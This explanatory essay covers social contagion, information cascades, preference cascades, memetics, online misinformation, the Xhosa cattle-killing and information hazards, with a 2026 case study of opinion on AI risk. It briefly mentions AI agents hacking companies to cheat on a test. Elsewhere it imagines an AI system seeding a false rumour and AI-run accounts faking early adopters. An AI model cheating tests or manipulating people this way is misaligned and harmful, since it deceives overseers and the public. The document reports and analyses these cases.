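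This is good evidence that reinforcement helps, but not that people need it. Many registered after a single email, and the behaviour still reached over a third of the people in the random networks. Centola expects reinforcement to matter more for more demanding behaviour, such as dieting or vaccination, which seems likely. The experiment also didn't test whether adopters would tell others about the forum, because all their buddies got an automatic email.

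Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, object that Centola and Macy's argument relies on nobody ever adopting below their threshold. They analysed a ring like the one above, with n people and a threshold of two, in which the idea takes n/2 steps to reach everybody. They then kept the links between immediate neighbours, replaced all the others with random long ties, and gave anyone with one adopting neighbour on the ring a small chance q of adopting at each step. With these changes, the time to reach everybody grows roughly in proportion to √n/q. If the population becomes a hundred times larger, the idea takes about ten times as long with long ties and a hundred times as long without them.

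Occasional early adoptions carry the idea across the gaps in the ring. Once enough neighbours in a row have adopted, two of their long ties will by chance lead to the same distant person, who then has the two contacts required. In simulations with 1,000 people, the idea spread faster with long ties whenever q was above 0.74%.

Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on data from real social networks, in villages in China, India and Uganda and among American college students on Facebook. In the simulations, a person with two adopting friends always adopted, and a person with one had a 5% chance of adopting at each step. Randomly rewiring a tenth of the links made the idea spread faster in all five sets of networks, and rewiring still sped up the spread when they cut the 5% chance to 0.1%. In the field studies they reviewed, each adopting friend after the first multiplied the adoption rate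 by less than five, so in practice adoption after a single contact can't be very rare.

Centola's result can hold for a hundred people over three weeks and still be a poor guide to a whole country, where having to spread from neighbour to neighbour slows an idea much more. However, Eckles and colleagues mainly measured speed. In their basic model, a person with one friend who has adopted the idea gets a new chance to adopt it at every step, so the idea can't stall permanently, but real people who dismiss a claim once may never reconsider it. I expect long ties to help spread beliefs that people sometimes accept from a single friend, which probably include most rumours. Tight groups probably matter more for dangerous or expensive commitments.

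### Committed minorities

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people must already hold an idea before everyone else adopts it. They studied 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the software paired group members at random and showed both the same photograph of a face. Partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on one name.

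The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name. They ran five pairs of groups. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and 25% to 31% of the other. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. In all five groups with larger minorities, between 72% and 100% were. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

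A simple model reproduces the tipping point. Each person remembers about a dozen past meetings and chooses the name that would have matched the most partners in them. Someone who happens to meet several confederates in a short time switches to the new name and then exposes others to it. With enough confederates, these switches outpace the returns to the old name. In large populations, the model tips when confederates make up 24.3% of the population. This threshold rises with memory length.

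Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value, and earlier work had suggested anything from 10% to 40%. Their participants were also paid for using the same name as others, a reason to conform that believers in a rumour may lack. Someone who disagrees with a neighbour about the tap water loses no money, although disagreeing may be awkward. The confederates stayed until the end, so the experiment doesn't show directly that the new name would have lasted without them. It probably would have in the groups where most people had switched, since participants would still have earned money by matching the majority. Centola and colleagues see a possible use for their findings in studying governments that plant covert supporters in online communities, where the fake supporters could bring a minority up to the size needed to change the majority's view.

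When an idea has a tipping point, the number of seeds can determine whether it spreads widely or dies out. Suppose the town with the water rumour has 10,000 residents with ten randomly chosen friends each, and that nobody except the seeds believes the story until at least three friends do. The anonymous post's hundred seeds are 1% of the town. Only about one other resident has three friends among them, so the rumour stops almost immediately. The AI system convinced nine hundred people, or 9% of the town. About 490 other residents have at least three friends among those nine hundred, so R is only about 0.55 in the first round. But these new believers give more residents the third believing friend they need, and R is above 1 from the second round. Nearly the whole town ends up believing the rumour without any further help from the AI system.

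The nine hundred are no more talkative or persuasive than the hundred were, and with simple contagion and a fixed R below 1 the rumour would still have died out. If people respond to how many of their friends believe something, a persuasive source might therefore start a self-sustaining cascade just by convincing enough people at the start. The example shows only that this is possible, because real thresholds vary and believers lose interest.

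### Influence or like-minded friends

The clustering of believers among friends is weak evidence of contagion, because people tend to choose friends who resemble them, which sociologists call *homophily*. Several friends who already distrust the water company might each believe the post on their own, and a map of believers in the town would look much the same as if they had convinced one another.

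Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this confounding with the old question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him. Or they might share a taste for thrills, which led them to become friends through a love of roller coasters and also leads them both to jump. Restraining Joey would protect Ian in the first case but not in the second.

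Knowing that Joey jumped first doesn't tell us whether he influenced Ian. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills, his friendship with Ian is evidence that Ian does too, and people who like thrills are more likely to jump. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when an unrecorded trait affects both friendship and behaviour, observation can't separate influence from the effect of the shared trait without strong assumptions.

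Some researchers instead look for contagion in one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so a stronger statistical link in that direction suggests contagion. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found this asymmetry.

Another approach is to compare people whose recorded traits are similar. In 2009, Aral and colleagues studied users of an instant-messaging service, some of whom had adopted a new online product. They matched users who had an adopting friend with users who had none but were similar on 46 personal and network characteristics, and attributed the remaining difference in adoption to influence. Shalizi and Thomas consider the study sophisticated, but note that the effect of any relevant trait missing from the 46 would still be counted as contagion. The remaining difference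 is therefore safer to treat as an upper limit on influence than as a measurement of it, at least where the missing traits make friends more alike.

Experiments solve the problem by assigning participants' contacts instead of letting them choose. In the health-forum study, buddies were assigned at random, nobody could change buddies, and nobody outside the study knew that the forum existed. Shared tastes and outside advertising therefore couldn't explain why the clustered networks did better. The setup is less realistic, though, because anonymous buddies who can't talk to each other are a poor substitute for friends.

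Estimates of R from ordinary records don't have this protection. If a person's adoption is attributed to any friend who adopted earlier, the count includes like-minded people who would have adopted anyway, and the estimate of R is too high.

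## When people follow others instead of their own evidence

Threshold models do not explain why anyone would wait for others to act first. One good reason is that other people may know something. A shopper who sees her neighbours loading bottled water into their cars can sensibly guess that they have heard about a problem with the tap water. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) modelled how such reasoning leads to an information cascade. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently built a similar model.

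### An information cascade, person by person

Suppose the town's residents decide one after another whether to switch to bottled water. The tap water is safe, but at the outset they think it is equally likely to be contaminated. Each resident has one piece of private evidence, perhaps an odd taste or a remark from a plumber, which points to the truth 70% of the time. Everyone can see what earlier residents chose but not what evidence they had, and nobody cares about fitting in.

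Ana decides first, using only her own evidence. It has a 30% chance of misleading her into buying bottled water. If she buys it, Ben can work out that her evidence pointed to contamination. If his does too, he also buys. If his points to safe water, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Chloe has seen both of them buy, but her own evidence suggests that the water is safe. Ana's purchase multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.7/0.3. Ben, having seen Ana buy, would buy 85% of the time if the water were contaminated and 65% of the time if it were safe, so his purchase multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.65. Chloe's own evidence multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. The result is

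(0.7/0.3) × (0.85/0.65) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.31,

which is a 57% chance of contamination, so Chloe buys bottled water against her own evidence. Dev comes next. He knows that Chloe would have bought whatever her evidence was, so her purchase tells him nothing. That puts him in exactly the position she was in, and he buys too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade.

If Ana and Ben choose differently, their choices cancel out and Chloe has only her own evidence to go on, as Ana did. When the water is safe, both buy with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and both stay with the tap with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. These probabilities also apply to each later pair until a cascade starts.

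| Residents so far | Cascade towards the tap (right) | Cascade towards bottles (wrong) | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of cascades therefore settle on the wrong answer. Chloe would have been wrong 30% of the time on her own evidence, so copying the others helps her only slightly. If 21 residents had instead shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 3% of the time. The residents have enough information between them, but once people start copying, their choices no longer reveal it. Someone who sees ten thousand residents in a row buy bottled water should be only 75% sure that the water is contaminated, the same as after the first two.

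An average reproduction number would miss this. Ana and Ben caused all the later purchases, and Dev's purchase caused none.

The first person matters even more if she is known to be well informed. If Ana's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Ben does best to copy her regardless of his own evidence, and the whole town ends up relying on Ana. If hers is right 69% of the time, Ben uses his own evidence and later residents are better off. Bikhchandani and colleagues concede that a single person is rarely so decisive in practice, but they advise anyone promoting a useful innovation to focus on persuading early, well-informed leaders. The advice works equally well for someone promoting a falsehood, or for someone who uses AI-run accounts to fake the first few adopters.

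### Why these cascades break easily

Suppose the water company now publishes a test showing that the water is safe. The test doesn't have to be very good, because it only has to outweigh what Ana and Ben knew. If people believe such tests are right more than 57% of the time, a resident whose own evidence points to safe water will go back to the tap, however many neighbours are buying bottles.

After the test breaks the cascade, residents start to use their own evidence again, but they may still return to the wrong cascade. Repeated evidence makes that unlikely. Bikhchandani and colleagues analyzed a case where private evidence is right 75% of the time and public reports are no more accurate. Without any reports, the thousandth person is in the right cascade 81% of the time. An average of one report per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

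A weak report released before anyone has chosen can do harm by making the first few choices less informative to those who follow. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore doubt that health authorities should always release incomplete findings quickly. Once a cascade is under way, further public evidence can only help, because people's choices no longer reveal anything.

One of their possible real cases is a New Mexico village with 84 maize growers. A hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. The speed of the reversal fits the theory, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that people tried the corn and didn't like it.

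The model also depends on people seeing little of one another's reasons. If residents could talk, Chloe might admit that she bought water only because Ana and Ben had. And if people can choose by degrees, for instance by buying more bottles the more worried they are, their choices reveal more of what they know. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that with a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one. Banerjee's model has a continuous range and still produces wrong herds, but it rewards only the exactly right choice. Wrong cascades are therefore most likely when the choice is yes or no and people can see what others chose but not why.

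### What happens in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the model into a game. Each participant privately saw a draw from one of two urns, then guessed aloud which urn it came from, so that later participants could hear. Correct guesses earned money. When the early guesses agreed, a rational participant would follow them even if her own draw pointed to the other urn. Cascades formed as predicted in most rounds where this conflict arose.

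However, participants can produce the predicted pattern without the predicted reasoning. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) used an experiment designed to distinguish the two, and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better than rational updating did. *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory* (Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein, 2005) repeated the test with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10% could make the deductions the theory requires.

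Matching choices don't prove that people have stopped using their own evidence. People choosing in turn may all make the same choice, even though each would have chosen differently given strong enough evidence against it. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Kariv (2004) measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices to distinguish this kind of herding from an information cascade, in which people ignore their own evidence.

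People who give their own evidence too much weight are wrong a little more often, but their choices tell those who come after them more. If Chloe sticks with the tap, Dev learns something about her evidence. Long, unbroken wrong cascades should therefore be rarer among real people than in the model. Outside the laboratory, people also make the opposite mistake. They count every purchase as fresh evidence, forgetting that others are copying. That would make a wrong cascade harder to break, because people would weigh a single test result against what seem to be thousands of independent judgements.

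### Hiding what one thinks

Chloe buys the water because she sincerely thinks contamination is more likely than not. People may also go along with a crowd they believe is wrong, because they could lose friends or a job if they disagreed. Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, which means misrepresenting what one wants or thinks under social pressure.

Suppose 60 of the water company's 100 engineers privately consider a new filter unsafe, but none wants to be the first to say so. Then one resigns and explains why. Two colleagues who didn't want to speak alone now speak up too, and once those three have spoken, ten more join them. By the end of the week all 60 have spoken, though nobody has changed their mind. Commentators call this a *preference cascade*. R was above 1 for speaking out but zero for believing that the filter is unsafe. As in Granovetter's riot, each person acts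 once enough others have, but here the thresholds are for speaking rather than rioting.

Testing the filter again would do little to start this chain, because the sixty engineers already think the filter is unsafe. They need to learn how many colleagues agree, or to have some protection if they speak up. Bikhchandani and colleagues also note that when sanctions hold a consensus together, a small shock topples it only if people happen to be close to the tipping point. An information cascade is always close to a tipping point, because so little evidence supports it.

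Real episodes often mix sincere and insincere agreement. Kuran and Sunstein named availability cascades after the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sun (2013) suggests in *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades* that such cascades may sustain myths about how people behave after natural disasters, despite sociological research that contradicts them.

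Some people start such cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs", activists who manipulate public discussion to advance an agenda, with results that are sometimes good and sometimes harmful. As safeguards, Kuran and Sunstein propose shielding civil servants from mass demands for new regulation and giving the public an easily accessible scientific database. The database could help people who sincerely misjudge a risk, but it would do much less for those who know better and keep quiet.

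### Telling changed minds from changed talk

Public statements alone can't show whether people have changed their minds or only become more willing to speak. The most direct check is to ask people the same question publicly and anonymously, both before and after the shift, and compare their answers. If public statements surge while anonymous answers hold steady, people are revealing what they already thought. If anonymous answers move too, some people have probably changed their minds.

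Some people conceal their views even from pollsters. A *list experiment* estimates how common such a view is by giving half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to agreeing with the sensitive one. If the average is 2.1 for the shorter list and 2.5 for the longer one, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

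Someone who has never thought about a risk may call it serious on the day it fills the news and forget it a month later, so pollsters need to ask how much an issue matters to people as well as what they think of it.

### A test case: American opinion on AI risk in 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were racing to build technology that could destroy humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that his post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. More resignations, Senate hearings and calls for a slowdown followed. In October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this an ongoing "preference cascade".

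The label fits some employees of AI companies. Mowshowitz points out that cultural pressure and a lack of permission discourage current employees from giving interviews about the danger, so those who do tend to be former employees. But AI researchers in general had not been hiding their concern. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) reports that more than half of 1,580 researchers surveyed in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* remarks that such views had never been a secret.

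The most useful poll of the wider public is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, because it compares 2023 with September 2026. The share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. More than four in ten on each side already admitted to the worry in 2023, so it can hardly have been taboo. The rise among liberals looks more like people changing their minds or paying more attention than like people voicing a worry they had kept to themselves. It also can't be attributed to one resignation, because it could have happened at any point in those three years.

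Other polls show that concern is widespread, but not that it grew. In a Politico survey of 2,064 adults in mid-September, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 48% wanted a pause in development. An AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64% think AI is moving too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans.

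Attention changed much faster. The pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues. Mowshowitz doubts that the full shift in opinion would remain after an adjustment for this.

Much of the spread may also have come from people reacting to the same news rather than following one another. Noahpinion lists other events that could have made people receptive, including AI solving a famous mathematical problem and AI agents hacking several companies to cheat on a test. Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google after Coxon left Anthropic, said he left because AI was already progressing too fast, which doesn't show whether Coxon's resignation influenced him.

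Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, sees an organised media campaign behind the episode, but grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Such a campaign would make its organisers availability entrepreneurs, but it wouldn't explain why earlier warnings spread so much less widely, unless the campaigners had also become better at their work. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that the warnings are sincere but wrong. A preference cascade could not settle that dispute, because the beliefs it reveals may be wrong.

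"Preference cascade" therefore describes some company insiders reasonably well but the public poorly, and it doesn't obviously fit politicians either. Nate Soares, who has long tried to interest lawmakers in the danger, said that members of Congress came into a September meeting asking "How much time do we have?" People who ask that are probably learning about a risk rather than revealing a fear they had kept to themselves.

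## Which ideas get passed on, and whether harmful ones last

Epidemic and herding models assume that some ideas spread better than others. Richard Dawkins offered a general explanation in *The Selfish Gene*, where he argued that evolution happens wherever something gets copied, the copies vary, and some variants get copied more than others. He called anything that meets these conditions a *replicator*, and proposed that ideas are replicators, like genes.

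Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, argues that a meme spreads because it is good at getting copied, whether it helps the people who hold it, harms them or makes no difference. The main rival theory is that culture is an adaptation that ultimately benefits human genes, which should limit the worst ideas.

### Four stages of copying

Heylighen, in *What makes a meme successful?*, divides copying into four stages. In *assimilation*, a person notices, understands and accepts the idea. *Retention* means remembering it, *expression* means putting it into words, pictures or behaviour, and *transmission* carries that expression to other people. A meme's *fitness* is the product of the four:

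fitness = assimilation × retention × expression × transmission.

Fitness is the number of copies in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, so it serves the same purpose as R. A later version, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Meme fitness*, defines transmission as the number of people each expression reaches. Suppose a quarter of the people who hear the water rumour believe it, and 40% of those still remember it when they get a chance to mention it. If they mention it 2.5 times on average, to two people each time, R is 0.25 × 0.4 × 2.5 × 2 = 0.5, as before.

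Doubling any one of the four numbers doubles R. But assimilation and retention are shares, so they can't exceed 1, while the formula doesn't limit how often people raise a subject or how many others hear them. If the rumour convinced every listener, R would rise to 2, and better persuasion couldn't raise it further.

Heylighen lists properties that help an idea at each stage. Novelty, simplicity and a respected source help people accept it, and usefulness helps them remember it. Some memes include a duty to convert others or to reject rival beliefs, and these can spread whether or not they are good for the people who hold them. Heylighen concedes that nobody can yet calculate the four numbers from such properties. Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer if the people who are easiest to convince are also the most talkative.

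### Copying or reconstruction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people don't copy ideas faithfully enough for selection to work on them as it does on genes. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he imagines people copying a drawing one after another. A random scribble soon degenerates, but a slightly uneven five-pointed star remains a star. Each person recognises it and draws the star they already know, so most of the information comes from their own memory rather than the drawing in front of them.

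*An Epidemiology of Representations* (Sperber, 2005) describes how listeners use a speaker's words as evidence of what she means and build thoughts of their own. Imitation also involves alteration, since someone who admires a soufflé tries to cook a good one rather than repeat the cook's every gesture. Sperber argues that songs and ideologies survive many retellings despite these alterations because the alterations tend towards the same few forms, which he calls *cultural attractors*.

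Sperber was answering Dawkins, who thinks the star is copied more faithfully because people have learned to recognise and draw familiar shapes. *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010), a blog post, adds that everyone in the chain must once have learned the star from somebody else. Blackmore describes the work of the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who distinguishes triggering an idea a person already has from conveying a new one. Gossip conveys new information in familiar words, so Boudry counts it as copied even though the listener had to work out the meaning. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, argue that cultural evolution doesn't require replication.

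This dispute makes little difference to measuring spread. R requires only that one person's adoption causes another's, and that an observer can say which beliefs count as the same. Sperber's objection matters more for predicting what survives retelling. If listeners rebuild a story from what they already think, a claim that fits local fears can survive careless repetition, but the subtler parts of a good argument will probably be lost after a conversation or two.

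### What people share

*The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 Twitter cascades, from 2006 to 2017, of stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. False stories also differed more from what users had recently seen and drew more replies expressing surprise and disgust. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so people were responsible for the difference.

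The cascades averaged about 36 posts, which gives an R of about 0.97 by the branching formula. That is far above the 0.23 for ordinary links on Twitter, partly because fact-checkers tend to pick stories that have already spread. The comparison also leaves out routine accurate reporting, which few people feel a need to check.

False stories also travelled along longer chains, but this and other differences in shape almost disappeared when *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) compared false cascades with true ones of the same size. Large cascades tend to have long chains whatever they are about. The simplest reading is that false news has a somewhat higher R but otherwise spreads like true news. The contrast that Goel and colleagues found between petitions and videos remained after cascades were matched by size.

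Long chains are rare for every kind of content. In Goel's earlier study of seven online settings, the great majority of cascades ended within one step of the person who started them.

Wording may matter as well. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, analysed more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, didn't find the effect consistently in other data. They also showed that the same method could make the letters X, Y and Z look contagious. Brady and Van Bavel later pooled many datasets and still found an effect, but a smaller one.

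In *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) tracked 664,391 registered American voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to fake-news sites. These people were older than the average user and more likely to be women and Republicans, and they seem to have retweeted manually. About one in twenty voters on the platform followed at least one of them. A false story can therefore reach many people through a few very active accounts, even if the typical reader never shares it.

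Ranking algorithms affect what people can share by changing which posts they see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the posts they would have seen in date order. The political posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other side, and users didn't prefer them.

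Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of the same platform, by then renamed X, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed moved users towards conservative positions on several issues, but switching away from it didn't move them back. Users had started following conservative activists the algorithm showed them, and kept following them after switching away. A temporary source can therefore have a lasting effect by changing whom people listen to, even if the people it persuades don't persuade anyone else.

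### Competition for attention

People can repost only what they notice, so memes compete for attention. *Competition-Induced Criticality in a Model of Meme Popularity* (Gleeson, Ward and colleagues, 2014) models this by giving each user a screen that holds one meme. At each step, a random user posts a new meme with probability μ and otherwise reposts the one on their screen. Either way, the post replaces the meme on each follower's screen. All memes in the model are equally appealing.

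Since a share 1 − μ of all posts are reposts, each post leads to an average of 1 − μ further posts:

R = 1 − μ.

If 2% of posts are new, R is 0.98 and the average meme gets 50 posts. Most get far fewer, and a few grow very large through luck alone. When new posts are very rare and users have similar numbers of followers, memes with more than 100 posts are only about ten times as common as memes with more than 10,000.

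When R is 0.98, just below the threshold of 1, a small advantage can greatly increase a meme's spread. A meme that is 1% more likely to be reposted than its rivals has an R of about 0.99, which almost doubles its expected total, to 98 posts. A 5% advantage raises R to 1.03, and the meme can keep growing until it is mostly displacing copies of itself. But if every meme became 5% more appealing, R would stay at 0.98, because users would still have only one screen each. A tool that made everyone's messages more persuasive would therefore not change the average R, but if only one group had the tool, it could push that group's messages over the threshold.

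How close real memes come to the threshold depends on how much of what people post is new. Among the links that Goel and colleagues tracked, about 77% of posts were fresh introductions, so R was far below 1. Memes also compete more for attention than for belief. A resident can worry about the tap water and burglars at the same time, though she may bring up only one of them at lunch.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

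Popularity on a screen costs a user almost nothing. Believing a prophecy cost the Xhosa of southern Africa nearly everything they had.

By 1856 the Xhosa had lost a series of wars against the British Cape Colony. In the latest, from 1850 to 1853, imperial troops burned crops and took all the cattle they could find. Then lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived with bulls on a Dutch ship, killed more than 100,000 Xhosa cattle. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) describes at least five prophets active in 1855. Some Xhosa had heard that Russia was beating Britain in the Crimea, and the prophets announced that the Russians were dead Xhosa warriors on their way home.

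In April 1856 a teenage girl, Nongqawuse, reported meeting two men by a river who gave the names of people long dead. They told her that witchcraft had tainted the Xhosa nation's cattle, and that if the people killed them all and stopped planting, the dead would rise and bring healthy herds. With her uncle Mhlakaza's help, she took visitors to the river and showed them the "new people", dark shapes in the water. Some visitors who had been ready to believe her left firmly unconvinced, but King Sarhili was convinced and ordered his people to obey.

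Most Xhosa never went to the river. According to Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, they had to weigh contradictory reports from other people along with the word of their king. The prophecy therefore spread partly by contagion and partly from the king, a common source with great authority.

The dead were due in mid-August. When they failed to appear, Sarhili said it was because people had been selling their cattle instead of sacrificing them. Further dates passed in November, January, February and May. Nongqawuse and Mhlakaza blamed the unbelievers, saying the new cattle couldn't rise until all the old ones were dead. This claim excused each failure and gave believers a reason to force their neighbours to join in. In one chiefdom, seven of the ten great councillors eventually gave way and killed their herds.

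About 85% of Xhosa men killed their cattle, some 400,000 in all. About 40,000 people starved to death, and at least as many left home to look for food. The colonial government gave almost all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its black allies.

Lungsickness strongly influenced who believed the prophecy. The disease never reached Chief Anta's herds, and his was the only chiefdom that refused entirely to kill its cattle. Chief Feni resisted until April 1857, when the disease broke out among his cattle and he started killing them, although the prophecy had already failed four times. An owner who expects his herd to die anyway gives up less by slaughtering it. Yet nearly all the Mfengu, who were allies of the colony, refused, even though they reported losing 90% or more of their cattle to the disease.

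The prophecy also sounded familiar, which makes it a strong example of what Sperber calls an attractor. Xhosa tradition held that the dead stayed close to the living and that the first cattle had come out of a cavern. Missionaries had been preaching resurrection for forty years. Between 1816 and 1819 an earlier prophet, Nxele, had told people to kill their red cattle and destroy their corn, and promised that the ancestors would rise. William Philip, a son of believers, later wrote that Nongqawuse was "setting a spark to things that were already known".

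### Disputes among historians

Governor Sir George Grey blamed a conspiracy of chiefs who wanted war. Bradford and Qotole recount in *A great debate* that the Xhosa writer W. W. Gqoba attacked that theory in 1888. Many Xhosa have instead blamed a plot by Grey. Kros (2022) reports in *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* that Peires doesn't take this plot literally but still holds the colonists responsible, and Grey above all. Conquest had made people desperate, and Grey used the famine to speed up the conquest.

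Peires also sees a class division. The Xhosa called believers "soft" and unbelievers "hard", and he thinks the soft were mostly common people who put the community first, while the hard were mostly men who had prospered from colonial trade. He admits the evidence is slight. The historian Helen Bradford objects that writers have paid too little attention to Nongqawuse herself and to her prophecies' criticism of Xhosa society. Peires rejects this as a feminist reading.

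He had also identified Mhlakaza as Wilhelm Goliath, a Christian convert and former servant of an archdeacon, which would explain the biblical parts of the prophecy. Davies (2007) argues in *Raising the dead* that the two were different men. Even if they were, the missions and Nxele could have supplied the idea of resurrection.

Davies recommends studying the many versions of the story in terms of the causes they have served. In 2021 the South African minister Gwede Mantashe invoked Nongqawuse against opponents of an oil survey. More recently, Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* used her story to illustrate a limit on how harmful an idea can become.

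### Deadliness and transmission

The limit comes from the study of disease. A host who dies stops infecting others, so a very deadly germ may spread badly. In the SIR model, adding a death rate α to the recovery rate γ gives

R = βS/(γ + α).

If nothing else changes, a death rate equal to the recovery rate halves R. But rapid multiplication inside the body can raise both a germ's death rate α and its transmission rate β, in which case a moderately deadly strain may spread best. Kulveit argues that the prophecy was too deadly to last and died with the community it destroyed, and that ideas passed between AI systems would not face this limit.

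The history fits the analogy poorly. A commenter on the essay points out that there are more than nine million Xhosa today. Tens of thousands of people lived through the famine, including many who had believed, and the movement ended because the last promised date passed and no one rose from the dead. The famine also came too late to hold back the spread. Deaths lower R only if the people who die would otherwise have kept spreading the idea, and most of these deaths came after most of the people who would ever adopt the belief had already done so.

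Parts of the prophecy also outlived the disaster. Nongqawuse's followers had awaited a redeemer called Sifuba-sibanzi, the Broad-Chested One, and Peires found that prophecies about him remained potent well into the twentieth century. The order to kill every cow did not last, but the hope that a redeemer would put the world right did, so whether the meme died depends on which of these one means. In the later prophecy that Peires quotes, peace arrives without any slaughter. Kulveit could fairly claim this as a milder variant replacing a deadly one, although it came too late to save the people who starved.

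The limit applies less to ideas that mainly harm people other than those spreading them, as Kulveit accepts. Europe's witch persecutions killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people and kept returning. Hofhuis and Boudry, whose research Blackmore summarises, studied the hunts around the German city of Trier and found no group that clearly profited. The trials were expensive and tore communities apart. But they mostly killed the accused rather than the accusers, and the accused often named others under torture.

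Some ideas spread through the harm they cause. News of a martyr's death can reach people who would never have listened to the martyr, and a widely reported suicide exposes far more people to the example than the person could have reached alive. The deadlier version of such an idea may well have the higher R.

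## Information hazards: how true information can do harm

The Xhosa starved because they believed something false, but true information can also do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, counts the risk of such harm as an information hazard, so a paper describing a dangerous technique can be one even if nobody ever misuses the technique.

Bostrom leaves out false information because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious. He also leaves out orders, such as a dictator's "Invade that country!", where the harm comes from the command and not from anything the soldiers learn. Whether information is a hazard can depend on whose side one takes. If the police learn where a burglar lives, that is a hazard for the burglar but benefits everyone else.

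### How dangerous information gets across

Bostrom distinguishes six ways, or modes, in which information passes from one person to another.

| Mode | What does the damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal virus |
| Idea | A general idea without the details | The thought that a fission reaction could make a bomb |
| Attention | Emphasis on something already public | Defence experts dwell on viral attacks, which suggests to an enemy that viruses are worth trying |
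| Template | A model that people copy | A child picks up the habits of delinquent friends |
| Signalling | What a message reveals about its sender | Good scientists avoid a topic that attracts cranks, so important work goes undone |
| Evocation | The way of telling | A vivid account of a disaster distresses people whom a dry report would leave calm |

Some hazardous information spreads by word of mouth more easily than the rest. A virus's genetic sequence is too long to pass on in conversation, although a computer can copy the file perfectly. The fact that something can be done is simple enough to survive many careless retellings, and it may be all that a skilled engineer needs to know.

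Attention hazards are easy to miss because the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. A public report that ranks a country's worst weaknesses saves them much of the work of finding out, and a better report helps them more. Drawing attention to information can therefore do harm even when it is "already on the internet".

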